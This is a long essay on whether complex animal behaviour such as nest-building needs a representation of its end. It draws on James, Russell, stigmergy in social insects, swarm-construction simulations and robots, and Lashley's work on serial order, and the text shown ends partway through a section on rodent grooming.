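# Instinct without foresight: whether complex behaviour needs a representation of its end

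## What is being asked, and what counts as an end

Nesting birds choose a site, build, lay, sit on the eggs, and feed the young until they can fly and find food for themselves. Birds of many species do all this in their first breeding season without being taught, and in an order that suits a result they have never produced before. Psychologists, philosophers and students of animal behaviour have long disagreed over what a bird needs in order to do this. Some hold that it needs only a tendency to do the right thing at each moment, while others think that something in its nervous system must represent the result.

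The breeding timetable of a single species makes the problem more definite. Emlen (1941), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Breeding Cycle of the Tricolored Red-wing*, described a Californian blackbird that nests in colonies of thousands. Mating begins at least four days before the first egg. The female builds the nest alone, typically in four days. She makes a basal platform on the first day, shapes the sides on the second, works in mud and wet vegetation on the third and adds the lining on the fourth. She usually lays the first egg the next day, then one a day until there are three or four. She starts to sit with the last egg or the day after it, sits for about eleven days until the eggs hatch, and broods the chicks for a few more days. Nearly all the males leave the nesting area when incubation begins, then return in time to help feed the young. The young get food in the nest for ten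 to twelve days and near it for at least another two weeks.

Other species divide the work differently. NestWatch's *Nesting Cycle*, a guide for people who monitor nests, explains that in some species both parents build or the male builds alone. The order of the tasks varies much less, and hardly any of them would be useful in another order, because a lining needs sides to hold it, an egg on a bare platform may roll off, and food brought before hatching is wasted.

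According to Emlen, a piece of breeding behaviour appears when the bird is in the right physiological state and meets the right external situation, which its own earlier work has usually produced. Building leaves a nest, the right situation for laying, and laying leaves a set of eggs, the right one for sitting. The order therefore depends on both the bird's hormones and the nest. Emlen concluded that internal factors closely regulate the cycle from the start of building to the start of incubation, and that the contents of the nest largely determine its timing from then on.

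The timetable explains what sets off each step, but it isn't enough to show whether the bird has some representation of a finished nest or of chicks. The bird could have only a set of dispositions to act, each tied to a hormonal state and a sight, or it could have such a representation as well.

### Defining instinct

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James began with the usual definition of his day, that an animal acts by instinct when its behaviour produces particular results "without foresight of the ends, and without previous education in the performance". An experimenter can check for previous education by controlling what the animal encounters as it grows up. Foresight is much harder to check because it concerns what goes on inside the animal while it acts.

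In *The Analysis of Mind*, Bertrand Russell quotes a different definition, which the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan gave in 1912. Lloyd Morgan held that instinctive behaviour is independent of prior experience on its first occurrence. It tends to the well-being of the individual and the preservation of the race, all members of the group perform it in a similar way, and experience may modify it afterwards. Russell thought that only the independence of experience was essential for psychology. He thought instincts were usually useful, but not always, since some do harm. He also defined an instinctive movement more carefully as one that the animal would make if the situation were new to it. He warned that instincts change as an animal matures and as the seasons turn, so behaviour that first appears in an adult is not necessarily learnt. For example, a bird that builds a nest at one year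 old but did not at six months may just have come into breeding condition.

Under James's definition, no instinctive act can involve foresight, because an act that did would not count as instinctive. The only question left is whether to call nest-building instinctive. Under Lloyd Morgan's definition, nest-building can be instinctive whether or not the bird has an inborn representation of a nest. His definition is safer to use here because it does not settle the disputed point in advance. James saw the problem with his own, noting that a writer could extend "instinct" to cover impulses that arise from the idea of a distant fact, which would mean dropping the restriction to acts without foresight. He did not want to quarrel about words.

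Foresight (James also writes "prevision") here means a representation of a future state that helps to cause the behaviour leading to that state. A bird might remember chicks, but if the memory had no influence on how it built its nest, it would not be building with foresight of chicks.

### Near ends and far ends

The word "end" is even less precise. When a female red-wing on her second day of building pushes a strip of leaf into the side of the nest, at least four things could count as the end of what she is doing.

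The nearest end is *the next local state*, in which this strand is tucked in and stays put. To represent it, the bird would need to anticipate only the next few seconds. The second is *the finished product*, a lined cup of a certain width and depth, which does not yet exist on the second day. The third is *the later use* of the cup to hold eggs and then chicks, which arrive about a fortnight after the lining goes in. The furthest is *the biological function*, the production of offspring that survive to breed, which is why nest-building birds exist.

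James objected to explanations that assume the animal has the last of these in mind. Naturalists name an instinct after the purpose it serves, such as self-preservation or care for the young, and then write as though the animal were guided by an idea of that purpose. In his view, hardly any animal could form such an idea. A cat runs from a dog because a barking thing of that sort makes it run, not because the cat is thinking of death or self-preservation.

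A bird could represent any one of these ends without the others. It might have some inner standard for a cup, and stop work when the nest matched, without knowing what the nest was for. An older female that had raised chicks the year before might expect chicks again, yet shape the cup one strand at a time with no conception of the whole.

A case that James borrowed from the German writer G. H. Schneider separates the ends further. Schneider broke down the hamster's habit of storing corn into three impulses. The hamster picks up the corn because it sees the corn, carries it off because of an idea of its burrow, and lays it down because it sees the storehouse. If that is right, the hamster on its way home represents a place that is out of sight, but it does not represent winter. Schneider was arguing for blind impulses, yet his analysis allows for a representation of something absent. The dispute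 is thus partly about how far ahead a representation reaches, not only about whether there is one.

Even people show the same gap. James remarked that people eat because the food tastes good and makes them want more, and that almost nobody at dinner thinks about its usefulness. A diner who has ordered foresees the meal in some detail, but need not foresee the nutrition that explains why appetite exists.

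"Does the bird foresee the end?" is therefore four questions, and evidence about one is not evidence about the others. If a bird mends a hole in its nest wall, that may be a reason to think it has some standard for the wall, but it is no reason to think the bird foresees chicks.

Emlen put live nestlings into six nests that were still under construction. The owners of four deserted. In the other two, the builder ignored the nestlings and carried on, and they ended up lost or partly buried in the lining. Two nests are a small sample, and Emlen's explanation was that sexual activity suppresses the response to nestlings. The builders were probably familiar with chicks, because these were second nests of the season. Emlen had not marked his birds, but he thought the owners of second nests had probably raised a first brood, and birds building for the second cycle were feeding recent fledglings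 at the same time. The result suggests that a bird can keep building as before even when it is familiar with chicks and has some in the nest, but it does not rule out that the bird is building for chicks it expects later.

### How blind steps come to fit one another

Natural selection can explain why the steps of nest building fit together so well, which is the strongest intuitive reason for crediting the bird with foresight. Suppose that females differ, for hereditary reasons, in how high the sides of a nest must be before they start lining it. Females that start too early lose eggs over the rim, and those that start too late are still building when the first egg is due. Females in between raise more young, and their daughters tend to inherit the same threshold. Over many generations, the trigger for each act comes to match roughly the state in which the previous act usually leaves the nest.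 The steps can therefore come to fit together through many past successes and failures, without any bird in the line ever having represented that fit.

Parts of the body also show this kind of fit, though they cannot foresee anything. Before they incubate, female songbirds develop a brood patch, an area of bare skin on the belly that warms the eggs. *Gonadal Condition* (2002), a study of white-crowned sparrows, repeats the standard description that the feathers drop out four or five days before the first egg, and the blood vessels in the skin then begin to grow and multiply. The sparrows followed this schedule only for their first nests of the season. In those nests, the skin began to change before there were any eggs to warm.

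The same species provides an example over a full year. Its spring migration, breeding, moult and autumn migration come in a fixed order. Wingfield and Jacobs (1999), in *The interplay of innate and experiential factors regulating the life history cycle*, say that the yearly change in day length appears to regulate this order. Day length is a dependable sign of the season, although it does not itself provide food for chicks. A bird that responds to it can breed at a suitable time without any idea of what makes the time suitable.

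If we infer from a bird's useful series of acts that it foresees their use, we repeat an older argument about creation on a smaller scale. William Paley held that well-designed things in nature imply a designer. *Teleonomy* (2023), a paper on the language of purpose in biology, recalls Darwin's reply that where organisms vary in heritable ways, and some of the variations matter for survival, selection can produce the appearance of design without a designer. The paper adds that Darwin's theory did not remove purpose from biology, but left reasoning about it in a complicated and ambiguous position. We would expect a useful sequence of nest-building acts equally from a bird with foresight and from one whose blind steps selection has fitted together, so observing that the sequence is useful cannot favour either explanation.

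A history of selection does not count against foresight, since a brain that represents outcomes would also be a product of selection, and some species may have one. Behaviour in circumstances that a bird's ancestors seldom or never met could distinguish foresight from a fixed series of steps. Selection fits such steps to usual conditions, and they can fail in unusual ones. James gives the example of a fish that bites at every worm. The habit is useful overall because more worms are off hooks than on them, but it kills the fish that meets an angler. If a bird did something apt in a situation new to its species, past selection of fixed steps would be a poor explanation. There would be some reason to doubt that the bird represented the end of its behaviour if it carried on with a step that no longer served that end.

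### Representing an end without being conscious of it

Foresight, as defined above, requires a representation of a future state that helps to bring that state about. A car's navigation unit has such a representation. It stores a destination and calculates the turns from it, so entering a new destination changes the turns. This is true whether or not the unit is aware of anything. A bird's nervous system might likewise contain a standard for the cup that governs its building, even if the bird experiences nothing like picturing a cup.

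Experience without foresight is just as possible, and James thought it was the normal condition of animals. He imagined the fly thrilled at finding the one leaf or bit of dung where she can lay her eggs, without needing to know or care about the maggot. He wrote that the broody hen sees the egg as a "never-to-be-too-much-sat-upon object". These are guesses about feeling that none of his observations directly support, but they do show that an animal can have rich experience without foresight.

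Older writers often failed to distinguish representing an end from being conscious of it. Schneider denied that the cuckoo lays in other birds' nests "with full consciousness of the purpose", and then treated it as impossible for her to have any notion of the other bird sitting on her egg. The second claim needs a separate argument, because a notion could guide her behaviour without her being conscious of it. Experimenters can alter a nest and watch what the bird does next, which can provide evidence about representation but little about what the bird experiences as it builds.

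### Three answers

James's answer was that the animal's present state and stimuli set off a separate impulse at each step, a tendency to do one particular act. Each step is "done for its own sake exclusively", and the series holds together because each act brings the animal to the stimulus for the next. Russell built a theory of desire along similar lines. On this view the red-wing needs no representation of the cup, the eggs or the brood, though the hamster case suggests that she might need some representation of the next state.

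A rival answer attributes more to the animal from the start. The animal may have a stored sequence, an order of acts held in the nervous system, or a template, an internal standard with which it compares what it perceives. A stored sequence could work like the pins on the cylinder of a musical box, which fix the order of the notes although nothing in the box represents the tune as a result to be reached. A template for the cup would represent the finished product, and if it guided the building it would be foresight of that end, whether the bird had inherited or learnt it.

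The remaining answer is that foresight comes with experience. James gives this answer too, a few pages after his account of blind impulse. He argued that an insect that never sees her eggs hatch must always lay blindly, but a hen that has hatched one brood can hardly sit on her second nest in perfect blindness. She must have some expectation of chicks, and it will probably encourage her to keep sitting. James limited the claim to the part of the end that the animal has experienced, so the hen may expect chicks and still know nothing of the survival of her line. This answer does not explain how a beginner behaves, since a bird that has never bred has no results of its own to remember. Many writers have taken that as proof that a first performance cannot rest on foresight.

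The answer need not be the same for every behaviour in a breeding season. A young red-wing might shape her nest cup by a template but feed whatever gapes at her on a local impulse. By her second brood, she might also incubate her eggs with some expectation of what they will become.

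## The view that each step has its own impulse

James modelled instinct on the reflex. Dust in the nose makes a person sneeze whether or not they know anything about airways, and he thought that a particular sight, sound, smell or touch sets off a particular instinctive movement in the same way. A cat retreats from a barking dog, pulls its paws out of water and draws its face back from a flame, and each of these is a separate tendency with its own trigger.

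The view requires animals to have an enormous number of innate responses, each closely fitted to a particular object. James accepted this because animals' bodies fit their surroundings in just as much detail. A bird with an oil gland also has a tendency to press out the oil and spread it on her feathers, and he found the tendency no more remarkable than the gland.

James used human habits to explain how an animal could spend weeks on a tedious task with no idea of the result. People lie on soft beds rather than hard floors and usually sit facing the middle of a room rather than the wall, and most of them could give no reason except that it seems natural. But as with the diner and the meal, a tired person who goes upstairs to bed presumably does expect the bed to be soft.

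### The lion and the hamster

James drew on Schneider to explain longer series of acts. Schneider sorted impulses by what arouses them. A sensation of cold makes an animal crouch. The sight of people running makes a person turn and follow. When wind and rain begin, the idea of shelter makes someone look for cover that is not yet in view.

In James's example, a lion's hunt involves a series of impulses, each with its own trigger. The hungry lion sets out because he imagines prey and wants it. He begins to stalk when he sees, hears or smells an animal some way off, springs when it takes alarm or he is close enough, and tears at it when he feels it under his claws and teeth. The acts come in a useful order because stalking usually brings the lion close, and being close triggers the spring. Such a lion could skip the stalk if an antelope ran into him.

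In Schneider's account, the hamster picks up corn and lays it down in response to sights, but he described the trigger for its journey home in two ways. He first attributed the journey to the idea of the dwelling, then wrote that the hamster feels an irresistible desire to hurry home as soon as its cheek pouches are full.

These descriptions are consistent if full pouches start the journey and the idea of the burrow gives it a direction. But full pouches might instead start a run along a familiar route, with each landmark or scent leading to the next, and then the hamster would need no idea of the burrow. Schneider's analysis does not show which explanation is right. An experimenter could try to find out by carrying a hamster with full pouches to an unfamiliar spot and seeing whether it still headed for home.

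If an idea can trigger an impulse, the view allows some representations of absent things. It rules out only an idea of the final result that connects all the steps.

James also mentioned a more rigid arrangement in some lower animals, in which the feeling of having carried out one step is a necessary part of the stimulus for the next, so the animal cannot vary the order. Such an animal responds to a trace of its last act as well as to its surroundings, but the trace concerns the past and need not include anything about where the series leads.

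### Russell's behaviour-cycle

Russell reached a similar position in 1921 from a question about method. An observer can see what an animal does but can only guess what it has in mind. Most people still think they can tell what an animal wants by watching it. If they are right, he argued, wanting must show in the pattern of the animal's actions, and we can define it by that pattern.

His model was hunger. A hungry animal is restless, goes to places where it has often found food, and sniffs and peers about. When it detects food it goes straight there and eats, and afterwards it may well lie down and sleep. From this Russell drew a set of linked definitions:

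- A *behaviour-cycle* is a series of voluntary or reflex movements that tends to cause a certain result and continues until the result arrives, unless death, accident or another cycle interrupts it.
- The *purpose* of the cycle is the result that ends it, normally with a period of rest.
- An animal *desires* that purpose for as long as the cycle is in progress.

He asked his readers to attach no ideas to "purpose" and "desire" beyond his definitions. In one of his illustrations, a hungry cat in a cage dashes about until it happens to lift the latch, then gets out and eats. By his definitions, the cat desired food from the start, but this means only that such a series of actions tends to end in eating, not that the cat was thinking of food.

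Russell treated a bird's mating, building, laying, sitting and feeding the young as a single behaviour-cycle, so on his definitions she desires full-grown young while she is placing the first strip of her nest. He held that at each stage she has an impulse to that particular action, and that foresight of the outcome does not guide her, at least the first time. These claims are consistent because, in his sense of the word, an animal can desire something without representing it.

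The definitions leave some doubt about where a cycle ends. A finished nest and a full clutch are also results at which one kind of activity stops and another begins. An observer could reasonably divide the breeding season into several shorter cycles, in which case the purpose of building would be the nest rather than the young. Russell gave no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

Russell argued that a cycle starts with discomfort rather than, as is ordinarily supposed, with the thought of food. He defined discomfort by its effects. A sensation is uncomfortable if it stimulates movements that tend to make it stop, and pleasant if it stimulates either no movement or only movements that tend to prolong it. On this account, hunger drives the animal out of its present state until it happens to eat, and an onlooker then supposes that it had the meal in mind all along. Russell thought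 that reflective people make the same mistake about themselves.

His theory allows that people sometimes know what they want. A conscious desire, in his account, is the same push together with a true belief about what will end the discomfort. People can easily be wrong about this, since only experience shows what makes a discomfort stop. Mistakes are rare with hunger, but he expected them in people who feel sexual desire and have little or no experience of satisfying it. A false belief can also create a new desire. A jilted man who really wants revenge may persuade himself that he wants to travel, and the new desire may be strong enough to send him round the world, although he will probably find the trip disappointing.

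Russell granted that in some reflective animals discomfort prompts the thought of what will relieve it, but he insisted that the discomfort is still the prime mover. Even if he was right, that does not rule out foresight. Thirst may get a walker moving while the memory of a tap two streets away determines which way she turns. The memory represents a state she has not yet reached and helps to bring it about, so she has foresight of the tap. The theory does undermine one common argument for foresight, that an animal must have a result in mind because it keeps going until it gets there.

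Russell was more cautious in his lecture on instinct than in his passage on birds. He conceded in the lecture that observation cannot strictly prove the absence of foresight, though he thought the facts irresistibly suggested that it was absent. His examples were a newborn baby that does not know it needs food to live and insects that lay eggs without concern for their species. Both examples concern only the most remote ends, so they leave open whether a bird represents the nest cup she is building.

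### The river and the falling animal

Russell tested his account on things that seem to show the pattern of desire but plainly have no desires. A river keeps moving until it reaches the sea or a hollow it could leave only by running uphill. Because its movement leads to a definite result and then stops, one might say that it wants the sea. Russell thought we do not say this because physics explains how water behaves. He added that if we knew enough about the physics and chemistry of animals, we might stop attributing desires to them too.

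His formal definition excludes the river because it counts only voluntary and reflex movements. These depend on the nervous system, in which a slight stimulus can release a large store of energy, much as a spark sets off dynamite. But this excludes the river because of what it is made of, although the pattern of movement was supposed to be the criterion. The patterns also differ, though he gave this little weight. A river that runs into a deep hollow stays there, even if the sea lies just beyond the next ridge, whereas the caged cat tries one movement after another until something works. Requiring that the movements vary when blocked would separate the cat from the river without mentioning nerves. It would not show that the cat foresees anything, since random attempts that stop when the discomfort stops would look the same.

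The other hard case is an animal that falls off a cliff. It struggles in the air, hits the ground and lies still, so its restless movement ends in rest. Russell gave two reasons for denying that it desired to land. One was that the fall is mechanical. The animal's centre of gravity follows the same path as it would if the animal were dead, so the struggles do nothing to bring about the landing. Nest-building passes this test, because without the bird's movements there would be no nest.

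His other reason was that an animal that survives a fall tends not to repeat the experience. This reason depends on what the animal does later, which the definitions leave out. Later behaviour is a sensible check on whether the animal wanted a result, but nobody can apply it to a bird still building her first nest.

Russell's theory can plausibly explain how impulses get an animal fed, but it is harder to see how a series of separate impulses could produce an intricate structure, with its parts in the right places, if nothing in the builder represents the whole. Neither Russell nor James showed in detail how that could happen, though later work on insects did.

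### Work that guides further work

In 1959 the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word *stigmergy*, from the Greek for "sting" and "work", to explain how termites rebuild a damaged nest. Each insect seems to work as if it were alone, yet the colony's work looks coordinated, a problem that Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*. Some biologists had treated the colony as a higher organism with laws of its own. Others had held that the only coordination was what observers read into the colony's work. Grassé proposed that the insects coordinate through the nest. The state of the structure triggers an act of building, which changes the structure, and the changed structure triggers the next act by the same termite or another.

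Termite pillars are his classic case. Workers carry soil pellets impregnated with a pheromone, a chemical signal, and at first drop them at random. Spots that happen to collect more pellets give off more scent, which attracts more workers with more pellets, and a pillar grows. If there are too few termites, the scent fades before the next one arrives and no pillars form. The pillars can end up regularly spaced although no termite has a rule about spacing.

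For paper wasps of the genus *Polistes*, the important cue is shape. Their nest is a single comb of six-sided cells that hangs from a stalk. A wasp can add a cell against one existing wall, or in a corner where it will share two or three. Theraulaz and Bonabeau report that wasps are about ten times as likely to build at a site with three walls as at one with two, so they tend to complete one row before they start another.

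Stigmergy can occur in an animal working alone. A solitary mud wasp can respond to her own earlier work, and in principle so can a bird. James's separate impulses would then form a coherent sequence because the growing nest provides the stimuli in a workable order.

### Four rules for a tower

Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1995), in *Modelling the Collective Building of Complex Architectures in Social Insects*, used computer simulations to find out how much builders can construct by following such rules. The simulated builders move at random over a three-dimensional grid and add bricks. They do not communicate and have no plan or representation of the whole structure.

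A smaller example on squared paper shows how this can work. Suppose that we are looking at a wall from the side, and that the builders can see only the squares next to them. They have bricks of four colours and follow four rules:

- If the square below holds a red brick, add a white one.
- If the square below holds a white brick, add a black one.
- If the square below holds a black brick, add a red one.
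- If the square to the left holds a black brick, add a grey one.

We place one red brick on the ground. Only the square above it fits a rule, so the first builder to pass puts a white brick there, and a later one puts a black brick on top of that. Two squares now fit a rule. The one above the black brick gets a red brick, which continues the column, and the one to its right gets a grey brick, which forms a ledge. Grey bricks trigger no rule, so the ledge grows no further. After nine levels, the tower has ledges at levels three, six and nine.

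The colour of the top brick determines what a builder does next, so a newcomer can take over at any moment. None of the builders counted to three, and no rule refers to a tower, a height or a gap between ledges. If we knocked off a ledge, the next builder to arrive would replace it, although nothing in that builder represents a tower with a piece missing.

Suppose we change the third rule so that a black brick is followed by another black brick instead of a red one. The column goes red, white, and then black all the way up. Every black brick gets a grey neighbour, so from the third level the ledges merge into a second solid wall. The rule applies wherever its condition is met, so this one change alters the whole upper part of the tower.

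### From the toy to the wasp's comb

The published simulations work on the same principle. On the six-sided version of the grid, a builder responds to the 20 cells around it, each of which may be empty or contain one of two types of brick, so nearly 3.5 billion local arrangements are possible. Theraulaz and Bonabeau needed rules for only a few of them. Builders following 13 rules made a structure resembling the nest of a *Vespa* hornet, with combs inside an outer envelope. A structure like the nests of *Chartergus* wasps required 39 rules.

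They also simulated the *Polistes* comb with two rules, one for adding a cell at a site with two walls and one for a site with three. When the simulated builders applied both rules at every opportunity, the comb came out lobed and deeply indented. When they applied the same rules with the probabilities found in real colonies, 0.057 for two walls and 0.55 for three, it came out round, like a natural comb. By preferring sites with three walls, the builders filled in each row before the next one got far, which kept the edge even.

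The simulated builders produce elaborate nests without any representation of a nest, so a nest's elaborateness does not prove that its builder has one. But the simulations have limits even as models of wasps. The more complex structures came from rules that the builders applied without fail, whereas real wasps follow theirs only with a certain probability. The builders also worked on a grid of six-sided cells, so they never had to shape a cell themselves. A bird that weaves a cup from loose strips of leaf has no such grid, and we cannot assume that a few local rules would be enough for her too.

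### Robots with a design in memory

Someone also has to find the right rules. A Harvard team worked on this problem with TERMES, a set of small climbing robots modelled on termites. *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2014) describes a system in which a user specifies a structure and software generates the low-level rules for building it. The team demonstrated the system with three real robots that used only their own sensors and coordinated through the structure they were building.

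In the basic version of the system described in *Distributed Multi-Robot Algorithms for the TERMES 3D Collective Construction System* (Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal, 2011), the user supplies a map of which positions should hold blocks in the finished structure. Before building begins, a program called a compiler looks for a single path that visits every ground position once and never rises or falls by more than one block at a time. It gives the robots this path and the height that the stack at each position should reach, which they carry in memory.

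Each robot fetches a block, climbs onto the structure and follows the path. It puts the block down at the first position where the design calls for another block, the next position is at the same level, and the one before is either higher already or complete. These conditions prevent steps too tall to climb and gaps too narrow to fill. Werfel and colleagues proved that any number of robots following the routine will complete the structure, without having to send one another messages.

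Journalists and publicists stressed what the robots lack. According to the Wyss Institute's *robotic construction crew needs no foreman*, each robot works without knowing which others are building, and the team can recover from unexpected changes to the structure. A caption in Rosen's *Termite-inspired robots build structures without central command* contrasts the robots' basic instructions with "a detailed plan of action". The contrast is fair if the plan means a schedule, because no robot has a list of which block to place when. But in the 2011 routine, each robot has a complete list of the finished structure's intended heights and consults it before putting down a block.

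The list represents a future state and helps bring it about. By the definition of foresight used here, each robot has foresight of the finished product, though surely no awareness of it. TERMES is therefore a poor example of building without a plan, but it shows that builders can share a plan of the product while local cues determine the order of work.

The lattice swarms are different because none of their builders stores a target. An engineer could design a tower, work out brick-colour rules like the four above, and then destroy the drawing. A representation of the tower would have helped to produce the rules, but the builders would not use it. Natural selection can produce such rules without any representation of the tower.

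The common claim that the plan of a nest is in the animal's genes could mean that the genes give rise to a set of local rules, or to something more like the robots' list of heights. Changing one item would have different effects in the two cases. Raising one number on a robot's list would make only that stack taller, as long as the robots could still climb it, whereas changing one colour rule altered every later level of the tower.

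### What *Polistes* and *Polybia* wasps do

Experiments on real wasps partly support the local view. In 1988 Downing and Jeanne altered nests of the paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus* during construction. In *Architecture of the insect society*, a review of research on insect nests, Caine, Robertson and colleagues (2025) report that the wasps built in a sequence of steps, mostly taking their cues for the next step from the existing structure. They mostly did this rather than correct the changes, even where the alteration made a normal nest impossible.

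Some of the results did not fit a simple chain. The wasps repeatedly rechecked certain measurements, such as the distance between the nest and the surface it hung from. In a pure stimulus-response chain, a wasp would finish the stalk, respond to the finished stalk by starting the comb, and have no reason to check the distance again. Each wasp also built stalks of the same length each time, but the length differed between wasps. Each wasp apparently has a set length at which she stops extending the stalk and starts the first sheet of comb.

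Building to a set length involves more than reacting to the result of the last act. It may still fall well short of representing a nest, since "start the sheet when the stalk is this long" is a local rule with a set value, like a thermostat's. James could accept reaching that length as one more trigger. The repeated checking suggests that several triggers stay active at once, and that a wasp can return to an earlier task when the state of the nest requires it.

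*Polybia occidentalis*, a tropical American wasp, is a harder case. A swarm of workers with a few queens builds the whole nest within about ten days. They make a comb, cover it with a papery envelope, hang the next comb from the underside of that envelope, and repeat the sequence. Larger swarms build nests with more cells. In *Scaling in Nests of a Social Wasp*, Jeanne and Bouwma (2002) compared nests of different sizes to see where the larger ones had their extra cells.

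Larger nests had both more combs and larger ones, and the difference was already present in the first comb. If every worker followed the same fixed rules, a large swarm might instead have added only more combs of the standard size. The first comb was still a poor guide to the final size of the nest, with a correlation of only 0.46. Swarms seemed to adjust as they built. A swarm whose early combs were small for a nest of 2,000 cells could add a fifth comb, and one whose early combs were large could stop after an oversized fourth.

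Jeanne and Bouwma concluded that cues from the nest are necessary but not sufficient to explain this pattern. They also considered whether the wasps build until the nest can hold them all, but that would not explain why a large swarm makes a larger first comb. The queens' laying could not set the pace either, because the workers build cells much faster than the queens fill them.

Jeanne and Bouwma suggested that information about the size of the swarm changes how workers respond to the same cue. As a comb spreads across the domed surface above it, the cells near its edge sit at an increasingly steep angle. In a small swarm, a worker might stop adding cells and begin the envelope when the angle passes 25 degrees. In a large swarm, the limit might be 30 degrees, which would produce a bigger comb and then a bigger envelope for the next comb to hang from. These angles are invented for illustration.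 Jeanne and Bouwma noted that nobody yet knew the real rules or how a worker senses the size of her swarm.

If something like this is right, the simplest form of stigmergy, in which the structure alone guides the work, is false of these wasps. The local-impulse view does better, because it has always allowed for the animal's present state to affect its response to a stimulus. A wasp could respond to the swarm's current size without representing the nest that the swarm will need. The late adjustments more strongly suggest a target for the whole nest, but the wasps might be comparing the nest they have with the swarm they are in, which would also require only present information.

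### What a successful model leaves open

A simulation that builds a nest without a plan proves that such building is possible, but not that any animal builds that way, because different mechanisms can produce the same structure. For example, a robot with a stored list of heights and a swarm with well-chosen local rules might build identical staircases.

Even the textbook account of Grassé's termites is unsettled. According to *Modern termites inherited the potential of collective construction from their common ancestor*, many studies of collective building rely mainly on simulations with untested assumptions, and several sets of observations have cast doubt on the pheromone that supposedly guides termite construction. *Substrate evaporation drives collective construction in termites* reports that researchers still disagree about which cue in the structure termites respond to. Termites also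 use individual memory and a sense of their own position and movement, though most researchers think these are not enough to explain the nest.

Simple-rule models of *Polistes* combs have a similar weakness. They account well for the variety of overall shapes, but they assume perfectly regular six-sided cells, so they are unlikely to explain departures from that pattern, according to *Ordering and topological defects in social wasps’ nests*.

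Studies that begin with the behaviour of real animals provide better support. *Stigmergic construction and topochemical information shape ant nest architecture* combines a model with measurements of how individual black garden ants behaved and interacted with what they had built. According to Caine and colleagues, this work found that the ants keep adding soil to piles that carry a nestmate's pheromone and stop when a pile is taller than an ant's body is long. The ant uses her own body as the measure, so she need not store a height for the pile. *Sub-cell scale features govern the placement of new cells by honeybees* proposes that the cue for honeybees is a small hollow in the wax where two cells meet, which a builder deepens into the start of a new cell.

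The most direct evidence against a stored picture of the nest comes from the stingless bee *Scaptotrigona depilis*. Some colonies build flat combs one above another, while others build one continuous spiral. Caine and colleagues report that when researchers gave workers from one kind of colony a nest of the other kind, the workers continued the pattern they found instead of rebuilding the one they had grown up in. So if these bees have any template for the shape of the comb, it is too weak to override the comb in front of them.

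## The view that the animal carries a sequence, a template or a goal

Stingless bees that continue whatever comb they find seem to build with little internal plan. Many naturalists have thought that birds have much more of one. In 1902 the ornithologist Charles Dixon called a bird's nest "the most graphic mirror of a bird's mind". He also dismissed "instinct" as a vague and meaningless term in the same passage, which is reprinted in the University of St Andrews' *The role of cognition in nest construction* (2015).

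Dixon's phrase could mean several things. A nest might reflect only the order in which a bird does things. The bird might also have a standard for what she is making, or some awareness of what she is working towards. She could follow an order without having a standard, or have a standard without any awareness of what the nest is for, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Lashley on the order of movements

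In the first half of the 20th century, many American psychologists explained ordered behaviour as a reflex chain, in which the sensations from one movement trigger the next. Karl Lashley, a neurophysiologist at Harvard, attacked this explanation at a symposium in 1948 and in print in 1951. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) reviews his argument and what later research added to it.

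Lashley argued partly from speed. If the feeling of striking a piano key takes a tenth of a second to reach the brain and set off another movement, it comes too late to trigger the next note when a pianist plays twelve notes a second, because the notes start only about 0.08 seconds apart. The next movement must already have been set off before that feeling could have any effect.

Lashley also pointed out that movements can continue when feedback from them is interrupted, and that mistakes can reveal what a person was about to do. Someone who says "par cark" for "car park" has produced the *p* too early, so it must have been ready before its turn. In a strict chain, nothing from the second word would be active until the speaker had finished the first. Later experimenters found that people can take longer to start a sequence when it contains more movements, as though they were preparing all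 of it.

Rosenbaum and colleagues suggest thinking of a plan as a memory for what is to come, which need be no more mysterious than a memory of what has happened. Such a plan can work together with feedback. When something presses on a walking cat's paw, the cat may bend or stretch the leg, depending on where the leg is in its step, because the state of the nervous system determines how the pressure affects the movement.

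Lashley's argument refutes the claim that all ordered behaviour is a reflex chain, but it has less force against the local-impulse view of nest-building. A red-wing takes four days to build her nest, which leaves plenty of time for the result of each act to trigger the next. She also responds to the look and feel of the nest, whereas Lashley was attacking chains that run through the sensations of movement. *Comparative psychology of serially organized behavior* notes that his critique had less influence on research with animals because his examples came from human behaviour, such as typing and playing an instrument.

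Even where Lashley was right, a stored sequence of movements need not include their purpose. In an experiment from Rosenbaum's laboratory, people slid a dowel across a table to move an image of their arm on a screen from a central circle to a target and back, sometimes steering round an obstacle. After a trial with an obstacle, they often made a needless detour on the next trial because the shape of the previous movement carried over, even though the path was clear and they could see the target.

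People can also organise a movement around its result. The same laboratory found that they will grasp an object awkwardly if this lets them finish in a comfortable position. For example, a waiter picking up an upturned glass may start with his thumb pointing down, so that it points up when he is ready to pour. His first grip depends on how he will hold the glass a second later, which is foresight of the next local state. The evidence for this foresight is that the start of the movement varies with its end, since a movement could be orderly without it.

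### How a rodent washes

Rodents groom fast enough for Lashley's argument about speed to be relevant. They usually combine strokes and licks in a loose order, but now and then they break into a fixed pattern of up to 25 movements. Berridge, Aldridge and colleagues (2005), in *Sequential super-stereotypy of an instinctive fixed action pattern in hyper-dopaminergic mutant mice*, divide the pattern into four phases:

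- The animal makes 5 to 10 quick elliptical strokes around its nose with both paws, which takes about a second.
- It makes 1 to 4 strokes with one paw, up to about the level of the eye, in a quarter of a second.
- It makes 1 to 5 large strokes with both paws together, usually passing over the ears, in one to three seconds.
- It turns, lowers its head and licks its flank for a few seconds.

Once the first phase has begun, an observer can predict each remaining action with roughly 80 to 90 per cent accuracy. The whole pattern occurs more than ten thousand times as often as it would if the animal combined the same actions at random. Mice, rats, hamsters, guinea pigs and ground squirrels each have their own version, but all follow the four phases.

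A rat apparently uses touch on its face to shape each grooming stroke, but can move on to the next stroke without it. In *Contextual control of trigeminal sensorimotor function*, Berridge and Fentress (1986) cut the nerves that carry touch from rats' faces, and the form of the strokes changed. The next year they reported that such a loss of feeling did not disrupt the rules for the order of the strokes. The rats' paws and muscles still supplied some feedback, so the result does not rule out every kind of chain in which feedback from one stroke triggers the next.

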